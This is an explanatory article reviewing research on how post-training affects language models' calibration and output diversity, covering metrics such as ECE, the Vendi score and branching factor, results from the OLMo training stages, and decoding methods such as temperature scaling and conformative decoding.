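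Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset. For trivia, another language model reduced each full-sentence reply to a short answer and judged which answers were equivalent, so its mistakes could put answers in the wrong group. Each answer's share of the samples also varies by chance. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time on average, that answer's share of 50 samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 14 for ten samples.

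### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the questions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions:

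ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model has 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 48 (80%) right. It has 50% confidence on 40 others and gets 20 (50%) right. The gap is 10 points in the first bin and zero in the second. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the questions gives an ECE of 6 points, or 0.06. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version that averages over nearby confidences instead of fixed bins.

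A low calibration error does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), penalizes this. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21. A model that gives 100% confidence when it is right and 0% when it is wrong scores zero on both.

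### Six configurations on four datasets

The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, were sets of math problems, and those in OpenMathInstruct-2 were mainly competition-level. The other two were TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

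Base and tuned models each answered in three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. This made six configurations, although only the mathematics datasets used the reasoning style. Every prompt included five example questions answered in the desired style, which gave the base models a document to continue.

Across more than 650 evaluations, calibration error was reliably low only when base models answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can be wrong on most questions and still be calibrated, as long as its sampled answers to those questions differ from one another.

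The table shows the calibration error of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, phrase | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

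The errors near 0.95 are suspiciously high, because a model would have to give almost the same answer every time and be wrong on almost every question. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for a single phrase. Their filter for such replies checked only the length of the first line, so misread replies may account for part of the error. These errors are also extreme cases, since the largest error for Mistral Small 24B on the same problems was 0.262 across all configurations.

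### Examples and preferences have different effects

Most of the tuned models in the study had gone through several kinds of post-training, so their results can't show which kind worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better.

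A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, and DPO does not. Suppose that on some kind of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and sampling at those rates is right 52% of the time. A model rewarded for each right answer gets the highest average reward by always giving the first answer. This raises its accuracy to 60%, but raises its confidence to 100%. In practice, preference training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits the effect.

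On this account, calibration depends on the training loss, not on whether the training text contains instructions. Training Olmo 3 on questions and answers before its base checkpoint should not have harmed its calibration, because that training used next-token prediction. One model lineage is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim also follows from the study's theory of why base models are calibrated.

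### Why next-token prediction produces calibration

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, and nothing in it refers to the meaning of an answer. The theory explains how calibration over meanings could still result. Suppose that on a certain set of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer, counting all phrasings, but is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this choice averages

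−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability of every phrasing of the leading answer until they total 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. If the network could easily learn that correction, training should already have made it, so the confidence of a model that has finished training should match its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the argument's three steps. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if adjusting the leading answer's probability, based on the model's confidence alone, cannot lower its loss.

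The Apple researchers assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem supports a weaker version, that training a slightly larger network makes the improvements a smaller one could represent. The assumption is plausible because it requires only that no simple change would improve the model, not that the model be the best possible.

To make "Canberra" answers less likely, a model has to adjust even its first token according to what its whole answer will probably be. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could do this if the network can already estimate, at each point, how likely its answer is to end up in the leading group. Their proof doesn't show that training would find this addition.

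Apple's researchers tested the argument by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers rather than the correct answer. Where the add-on predicted well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly for step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration was worse in those cases. The test can therefore indicate, without an answer key, where a base model is likely to be calibrated.

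The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Why reasoning upsets calibration

A model that reasons step by step usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts. If it could, the reasoning would be unnecessary. This makes the correction to its confidence hard to learn, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

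The theory doesn't predict whether confidence will be too high or too low. On both mathematics datasets, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer to a GSM8K question was almost always right, but many attempts gave other answers. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is correct. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the competition problems.

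Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reached a more favourable conclusion about tuned models. They collected 685,000 long answers from twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, and compared four measures of confidence. Agreement between ten sampled answers was well calibrated, but the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being true, and a product of token confidences were not.

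The two studies measured different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model about each option separately and counted how often it judged that option correct. Agreement is easier to reach this way than on a free answer. One of their main summaries is the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a model that was 20 points underconfident at every level. Their reliability diagrams also show that agreement aligns well with accuracy. Still, their result is stronger evidence that agreement remains informative after tuning than that 70% agreement means 70% accuracy on any task.

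### Matched pairs on multiple-choice questions

On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D are a direct measure of its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this confidence for base and tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They ran each tuned version with and without its chat template. The table gives averages over the six models.

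| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned, without chat template | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Tuning thus raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points (the paper writes both differences with percent signs), roughly tripling the error. The chat template added another 2.7 points to the error. The increase in error from tuning alone ranged from 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 32 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

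The template matters partly because it marks who wrote what. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models an answer and asked how confident they were in it. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer was in the assistant's message than when the same answer was in the user's. A user can therefore get a better estimate by pasting a model's answer back as if it were the user's own and asking how confident the model is in it.

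Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also compared probabilities with stated confidence, using three matched pairs of base and tuned models on three benchmarks. After tuning, calibration error rose in all nine comparisons for answer probabilities but fell in six of the nine for stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B got 82.2% of grade-school science questions right both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, which was too high but closer to its accuracy. Base models are poor at stating their confidence, so tuning can make their stated confidence more accurate even while it makes their probabilities less reliable.

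Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations for each answer. After tuning, the explanations for a given question were more alike in all nine comparisons, although the wording within each explanation was not consistently less varied. On the one benchmark where the researchers checked, this held even when the base and tuned models chose the same answer and the explanations were equally long. Tuning also reduces variety in open-ended writing. In question answering, five matching explanations from a tuned model are weaker evidence than they appear because they are less independent of one another.

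### Label smoothing

One remedy, label smoothing, changes the targets used in supervised fine-tuning. Ordinarily, the loss is lowest when the model gives the demonstration's next token a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this target to about 0.9 and spreads the remainder evenly over the vocabulary, so becoming almost certain no longer reduces the loss.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned several base models with and without label smoothing. In models trained on the Tulu 3 collection of instructions, smoothing reduced calibration error on MMLU from 9.6 to 2.8 points for Mistral-7B, from 5.0 to 1.2 for Llama 3 8B and from 34.1 to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy changed by no more than half a point. Smoothing helped much less with Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that small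 models with large vocabularies can't easily concentrate probability enough to be overconfident, which leaves little for smoothing to correct.

These results show that supervised fine-tuning alone can harm calibration, whereas Apple's fine-tuned Mistral stayed fairly well calibrated. The next-token loss favours calibration only on text similar to the training text, and exam questions differ from much of what an assistant model trains on. The two studies also measured confidence differently.

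Label smoothing may have a cost that doesn't show up in multiple-choice tests. A model that matched the smoothed targets exactly would, at every step, put almost 10% of its probability on tokens spread across the whole vocabulary. Long answers sampled at T = 1 would then be full of nonsense unless a truncation sampler removed the low-probability tokens. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether the benefit survives preference training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) focuses instead on the reinforcement learning stage, where it combines the reward for a correct answer with a measure of how well that answer agrees with the model's other answers.

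### What a higher temperature can repair

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without retraining. It divides the logits by a fixed T before computing confidence, with T chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on questions with known answers. Suppose a tuned model gives its preferred answer 95% on a set of two-option questions but is right only 80% of the time. Scaling with T = 2.1 turns 95% into 80% and 99% into 90%. If the answers at 99% were right about 90% of the time, the same T corrects both confidence levels. Accuracy stays the same because scaling doesn't change the order of the options.

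In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF had made a model's probabilities look miscalibrated and that raising the temperature largely corrected them. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report also showed worse calibration after post-training. Such reporting has become rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

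A newer method, DACA, doesn't need an answer key. According to *BaseCal* (2026), it chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It works mainly for multiple-choice questions, because in free-form answers the two models rarely produce the same tokens.

Rescaling only helps a user if the original probabilities distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard two-option questions, always with 99.9% confidence, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. A suitable temperature lowers every confidence to 75% and brings the ECE to zero, but a user still can't tell which answers to check. Müller and colleagues found that many tuned models come close to this, putting nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question. Mistral's tuned models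 were an exception. Among reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models kept their probabilities spread out, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did not.

Sampling answers at a higher temperature affects accuracy, unlike rescaling a probability after the model has produced it. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried a range of temperatures on GPT-3.5 and found that gains in what they call calibration came with losses in accuracy. Their measure is really about ranking, since it gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Rewording the question improved the ranking without reducing accuracy. For the chat version of Llama 2 on TriviaQA, spreading twelve samples over six wordings raised the measure from 79.2% to 83.6%. The base version started higher and rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%.

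### Why a low temperature inflates agreement

Sampled answers agree more often at a lower temperature, as with the tokens A, B and C earlier, but the most common answer is no more accurate. Suppose a calibrated base model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Over many such questions, the 50% answer is right half the time.

| Temperature | Share of the leading answer | How often the leading answer is right | Overconfidence |
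|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| 0.25 | 87% | 50% | 37 points |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

A lower temperature helps a user who draws only one answer, but a user who draws many at T = 1 and takes the most common one already has that benefit. The calculation is only approximate for longer answers, because temperature acts on every token and can change which meaning is most likely, especially if the model can phrase one answer in many ways and another in only a few.

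Even so, researchers often measure agreement at temperatures below 1. Cox and colleagues sampled Llama models at 0.6, and *BaseCal* computes semantic entropy at 0.5. An answer with 70% agreement in those samples would usually have less at T = 1, the temperature at which Apple found base models calibrated.

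## Where variety is lost during training: the OLMo models

In Apple's comparison of three Mistral versions, calibration became poor at the DPO stage rather than at supervised fine-tuning. Testing whether variety is lost at the same stage requires a copy of the model from after each stage. Few developers publish these copies, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) measured how much more alike the stories from OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B become at each stage, and concluded that DPO reduces variety the most. Later studies of OLMo models also found that post-training reduces variety, but several found the largest loss at supervised fine-tuning.

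### Fifty stories from one premise

The task came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post a premise and others write the story. Peeperkorn and colleagues chose 53 premises with at least 50 human stories each, from a collection that predates the wide use of language models. For every premise, each model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens at T = 1 and top-p = 0.95.

A base model given a premise may not write a story. To keep it on task, the researchers followed the premise with the first 20 tokens of a human story, using a different story for each of the 50 attempts. Tuned models received the same openings, either as plain text to continue or in the chat template with an instruction to write a story. The openings add some variety, but equally for every model.

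The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different texts a set contains. It starts with a matrix K of the similarities between every pair of N texts, in which each text has a similarity of 1 with itself:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

Here the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/N, which add up to 1 and reflect how the texts fall into groups. If 50 stories form five equal groups, identical within each group and with nothing in common between groups, five eigenvalues are 0.2 and the score is 5. If 40 are copies of one story and 10 are copies of another, the score is 1.65, less than 2 because the second story is rarer. Peeperkorn and colleagues calculated the score once from shared word sequences and once from embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

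They also compared the models' stories with the human ones. Each story is a point in embedding space, surrounded by a sphere that reaches its third-nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of the model's stories that fall inside the spheres around human stories, and recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the spheres around the model's. A model that wrote only competent detective stories would have high precision and low recall.

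### Which stage costs most

Tuning lowered the Vendi scores and recall of all five models tested (the two OLMos, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). Precision rose, so individual stories from the tuned models were more like human stories, but the lower recall means that together they covered less of the human range. The chat template usually reduced variety further.

In the OLMo models, variety fell at supervised fine-tuning and again at DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage only OLMo 2 had, made little difference. Peeperkorn and colleagues show the sizes of these drops only in charts. The evidence against DPO comes mainly from recall and from Mauve, a score that combines quality and variety. Both fell much more steeply at DPO than at fine-tuning.

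Two later studies measured how variety changes at each stage of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) took ten responses to each prompt from the same OLMo 2 checkpoints. It used a separate base model to measure how hard the last response was to predict after the other nine, with a penalty for incoherent text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the distance between embeddings on 15 tasks for two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score.

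| Model and prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, general requests (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −32 | −9 | −1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, open-ended requests (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −23 | −12 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss in every row. (For the DPO drop on general requests, Khoriaty and colleagues print a p-value of 1.0 while calling the drop significant. The size of the effect suggests that the p-value is the mistake.)

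Part of the disagreement over OLMo 2 probably comes from the prompts. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model each request as bare text, which it may have continued without answering. Their measure counts such digressions as variety if they are coherent. Fine-tuning would remove most of these digressions, which would make the loss of variety look larger. The story openings that Peeperkorn and colleagues used prevent much of this, so their comparison better shows what happens to variety among actual stories.

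The Olmo 3 results suggest that training data matters as much as method. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two other models. The fine-tuning for Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost most of its variety, and used examples from a wider set of sources. It restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. The two models ended with similar amounts, 34% and 38% of the base model's variety.

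*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce variety. It can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of the training data. The evidence more consistently links preference training to reduced variety. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* compared groups of simulated people and found that models with preference training generally showed less variety than versions with instruction fine-tuning alone.

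Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether Think's answers were alike because it reasons before answering. They made it skip the reasoning by starting its reply with an empty thinking section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but on almost every task the final answers became no more varied. The narrowing is therefore in the weights, and a user can't remove it by turning the reasoning off.

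### How a reward reshapes the distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. In practice the starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning already, but calling it "base" keeps the formula simple. The best possible solution has an exact form:

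tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

Here y is a whole response, and ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and raters slightly prefer the first, so its reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the first answer's odds of 1.5 to 1 by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39. The odds become about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. With β = 0.25, the probability is 99%. When β is small, the formula turns a modest preference into near-certainty, even if the raters considered both answers good.

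*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution and notes that every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. It presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto a few answers, but the guarantee is weak. If the reward difference in the example were 5 instead of 1, the second answer would still be possible, but the odds against it would be about 33,000 to 1.

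Rewarding two correct solutions equally doesn't change their relative odds, so if one starts at 95% and the other at 5%, a reward for correctness won't bring them closer together. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies equal rewards and a small β as two common conditions under which the objective's optimum is itself a concentrated distribution. Better optimisation would not restore variety under those conditions.

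The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs can stop well short of it. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty (β = 0). At the end point, such a model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. The tested models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they solved only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

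### A preference for typical text

If equally good answers keep their original odds, preference training should not narrow a choice between two equally good jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it does because raters favour text that is familiar and easy to read. They add this to the reward as a multiple of the response's log-probability under the base model:

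reward(y) = quality(y) + α ln base(y)

A positive α means that, of two equally good responses, the more typical one gets the higher reward. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

tuned(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

Among responses of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to a power greater than 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. A 60/40 split becomes 0.6⁶ to 0.4⁶, or 92% to 8%. This is the same result as in the earlier example, but here the two answers are equally good.

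Sampling at temperature T also raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so a power of 6 corresponds to T = 1/6. The match would be exact only if temperature were applied to whole responses, but samplers apply it to one token at a time. In practice, raising the temperature does not reliably restore the variety.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses matched for prompt and correctness rating, the more probable response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 using probabilities from two different base models, each with a margin of 0.07.

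That is good evidence that raters prefer more probable text, but equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the measured preference may be for better writing. The estimates also use log-probability per token, so one can't insert them directly in the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater won't remove it, because a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reproduce it.

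To restore variety, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers worked about as well or better. On simple questions with many possible answers, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities when the request was only for many answers, and 84% when it also asked for probabilities. These results suggest that a tuned model can still produce much of the variety that is missing when a user asks for one response at a time.

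### Mixing the base model back in

Conformative decoding, the method that Peeperkorn and colleagues propose, restores some variety without changing the prompt or the weights. It runs the tuned model and its base model side by side. At each step, the tuned model computes its probabilities and top-p discards the unlikely tokens. The base model then scores the tokens that remain, and the program combines the two:

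score(v) = γ ln tuned(v) + (1 − γ) ln base(v)

It converts the scores back into probabilities, draws a token, and gives that token to both models before the next step. Peeperkorn and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which weights the models equally. (They write that a higher γ would increase variety, but in their formula γ is the tuned model's weight, so a lower γ should do so.)

Suppose the two answers in the 60/40 example are single tokens, which the tuned model gives 92% and 8%. Top-p at 0.95 keeps both, and the mixture gives them 80% and 20%. Preference training would have produced the same split with β at 1 instead of 0.5, so in a choice like this one, mixing the models equally has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the base model. But if the tuned model had given the first token 96%, top-p would have removed the second, and mixing could not have restored it. Mixing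 before truncation would avoid this problem, and in early trials it increased variety more, but the text was often poor.

On the story task, the method significantly increased variety within each premise for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became less varied. Llama had lost the least variety in tuning, so there was less to restore. Across all premises, recall rose for every model, and precision stayed the same or improved slightly. The gains were modest, and generating each token requires running two models. Peeperkorn and colleagues relied on automatic measures throughout, partly because reading dozens of stories to judge how much they differ would exhaust human raters.

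### Most of the narrowing comes at the start

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked for the places in a response where the narrowing happens. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses, and N is the length of a response in tokens. The branching factor would be 4 for a model that always chose among four equally likely tokens, and close to 1 for a model with only one plausible token at every step.

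Tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and could reduce it tenfold at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the tuned model two or three. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor also fell as a response went on, because each token limits what can follow. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then generally declined again.

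In another experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B generated the responses, but the smaller tuned version of Llama 3 8B supplied a word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. Yang and colleagues infer that the predictable continuations already exist in the base model, and that tuning mainly leads to them through stock openings such as "Sure". The experiment supports this explanation of the narrowing, but it doesn't rule out other effects of tuning.

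Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied the first 20 tokens in their story experiment, so they skipped the positions where tuning narrows the choice most. Their figures may therefore understate how alike a tuned model's stories are when a user gives only a premise.

Yang and colleagues measured how each training stage of OLMo 2 changed the branching factor on their own story task. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%, so the stage that is the main cause can differ even within one model family.

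The same study also compares base and tuned versions of the same models as sampling becomes more random, which Grover's experiment did not do. The table gives accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
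| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The large base model lost 14.5 points and its tuned version lost 2.6, which supports Grover's claim that tuning makes accuracy less sensitive to sampling, at least up to T = 1. The small base model lost 17 points and its tuned version lost 12.5, but each score has a margin of 4 to 5 points, so that difference could be chance.

### When fewer answers are better

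Some of the variety that post-training removes is error. A model that gives only the right answer to an arithmetic problem has lost nothing a user would want. Yang and colleagues accept that a low branching factor may be desirable for such questions.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety came from removing mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all of a model's outputs and again among only the correct ones. If variety falls among all outputs but not among the correct ones, tuning has removed only mistakes. On the programming problems in HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct outputs. The share was 38% on a second programming set, 57 to 64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable formatting rules. Removing mistakes therefore explains most of the loss in programming but little of it in following instructions.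 The HumanEval figure depends on how variety is measured, however, because Think's correct solutions were much alike when programs were compared by structure.

Stories have no answer key, so a language model judged them. It preferred the stories of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The tuned models are better for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for a writer looking for ideas. The comparisons did not measure that loss of variety because the judge never saw the 16 stories together. The judge may also share the human preference for typical text. Losing variety is harder to defend on contested questions. On a set of prompts about people's values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety.

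Not all variety is worth having. Think's stories were more alike in content than the base model's but more varied in wording, so a measure based on vocabulary would have recorded an improvement. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, propose counting only differences that a user would find meaningful, which depend on the task. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should differ in method but not in the answer. Two replies to "name one Spanish-speaking country" should name different countries, and two stories should differ in things like plot or setting.

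Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether 105 pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Language models given a definition of a meaningful difference for each task matched the majority view closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was lower for embedding distance (0.78), the kind of measure behind most of the OLMo results, and for vocabulary (0.63).

Useful variety would then be what remains after discarding unacceptable responses and merging those that a user would regard as the same. Karouzos and colleagues discarded unacceptable responses on six tasks, and Jain and colleagues developed a way to merge equivalent ones, but neither study combined the two steps. Applying both to the OLMo checkpoints would show how much of the variety lost at each stage matters to users.

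## Asking for a random city: why a higher temperature does not restore variety

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that a higher temperature usually can't recover the variety that post-training removes, even though it moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. In their opening example, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and at its default temperature it nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile". They give no counts for this example, and their experiments use open-weight models because the analysis needs the probability of every token.

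They blame two faults in the probabilities, poor order calibration and poor shape calibration. A token is valid if at least one acceptable answer can follow from it. A model has order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable answers that begin with it. For example, "San" should be a more likely first token than "Valpar" because more cities start with it. Both terms differ from calibration as used earlier, which concerned confidence that an answer is right. Shape calibration treats all acceptable answers as equally desirable, which suits picking a random city better than writing a story.

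### When the shape is wrong

Suppose every answer is a single token. One city has a logit of 14, nine other cities each have a logit of 8, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens each have a logit of 0. The table's last column gives the effective number of different cities, ignoring nonsensical answers. It would be 10 if all ten cities were equally likely.

| Temperature | Favourite city | Other nine together | Nonsense | Effective number of cities |
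|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 1.2 |
| 1.25 | 57% | 4% | 39% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 3% | 79% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 3.7 |

The other nine cities together never get much above 4% of the probability, compared with 90% if all ten were equally likely. Most of the probability that the favourite loses goes to nonsensical tokens, because there are so many of them.

This model correctly ranks all ten cities above the nonsense, and only the probabilities it assigns are wrong. Top-k with k = 10 would remove the nonsense, and a very high temperature would then make the cities almost equally likely. But a sampler has no way to determine that there are ten cities. At T = 2, each of the other nine cities has about 5% of the favourite's probability, so min-p at 0.1 would leave only the favourite, while min-p at 0.04 would keep all ten.

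Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this situation when they asked the tuned Llama-3.1-8B for a random US state. They gave one cutoff rule the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. With this rule and a suitable temperature, the model produced only real states and spread its answers evenly among them. The researchers also tried many settings of top-k, top-p and min-p at many temperatures, but none achieved both results.

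The problem gets worse in longer answers. One of the paper's theorems assumes that each token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the probability of the token ranked above it. If only the top two tokens are valid, the invalid ones have a combined probability of q². Keeping that at 1% requires q = 0.1, which splits the valid draws 91% to 9%. Ten such choices allow 1,024 valid sequences, but the effective number is only about 21. A higher temperature raises q and evens out the split, but at q = 0.5 a quarter of the draws at each step are invalid. Real probabilities don't fall this regularly, but when Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had to produce two, three or four random digits, the trade-off between validity and variety became harsher with each added digit.

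### When the ranking is wrong

Suppose a model ranks seven tokens in the order city, city, nonsense, city, nonsense, nonsense, city. Keeping only the top two excludes all the nonsense but loses half the cities, while keeping every city requires keeping all seven tokens, including the three nonsensical ones. Changing the temperature can't fix this because it never changes the order. The losses also multiply over successive choices, so if ten choices in a row each discard half of the valid continuations, fewer than one in a thousand of the valid answers can still appear.

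Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for this fault in open-ended writing by having Qwen3.5-35B begin a very short story with "In". They forced various tokens into the next position and let the model finish each story by greedy decoding. A language model then scored the stories out of 10, and a token counted as valid if its story scored at least 9. Some valid tokens ranked below invalid ones. The 208th-ranked token produced "Ineeded to write a story", and its story scored 7. The 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and led to a story that scored 10, while the 508th, a Chinese word, led to one that scored 5. "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to a story set in Darth Vader's castle that also scored 10.

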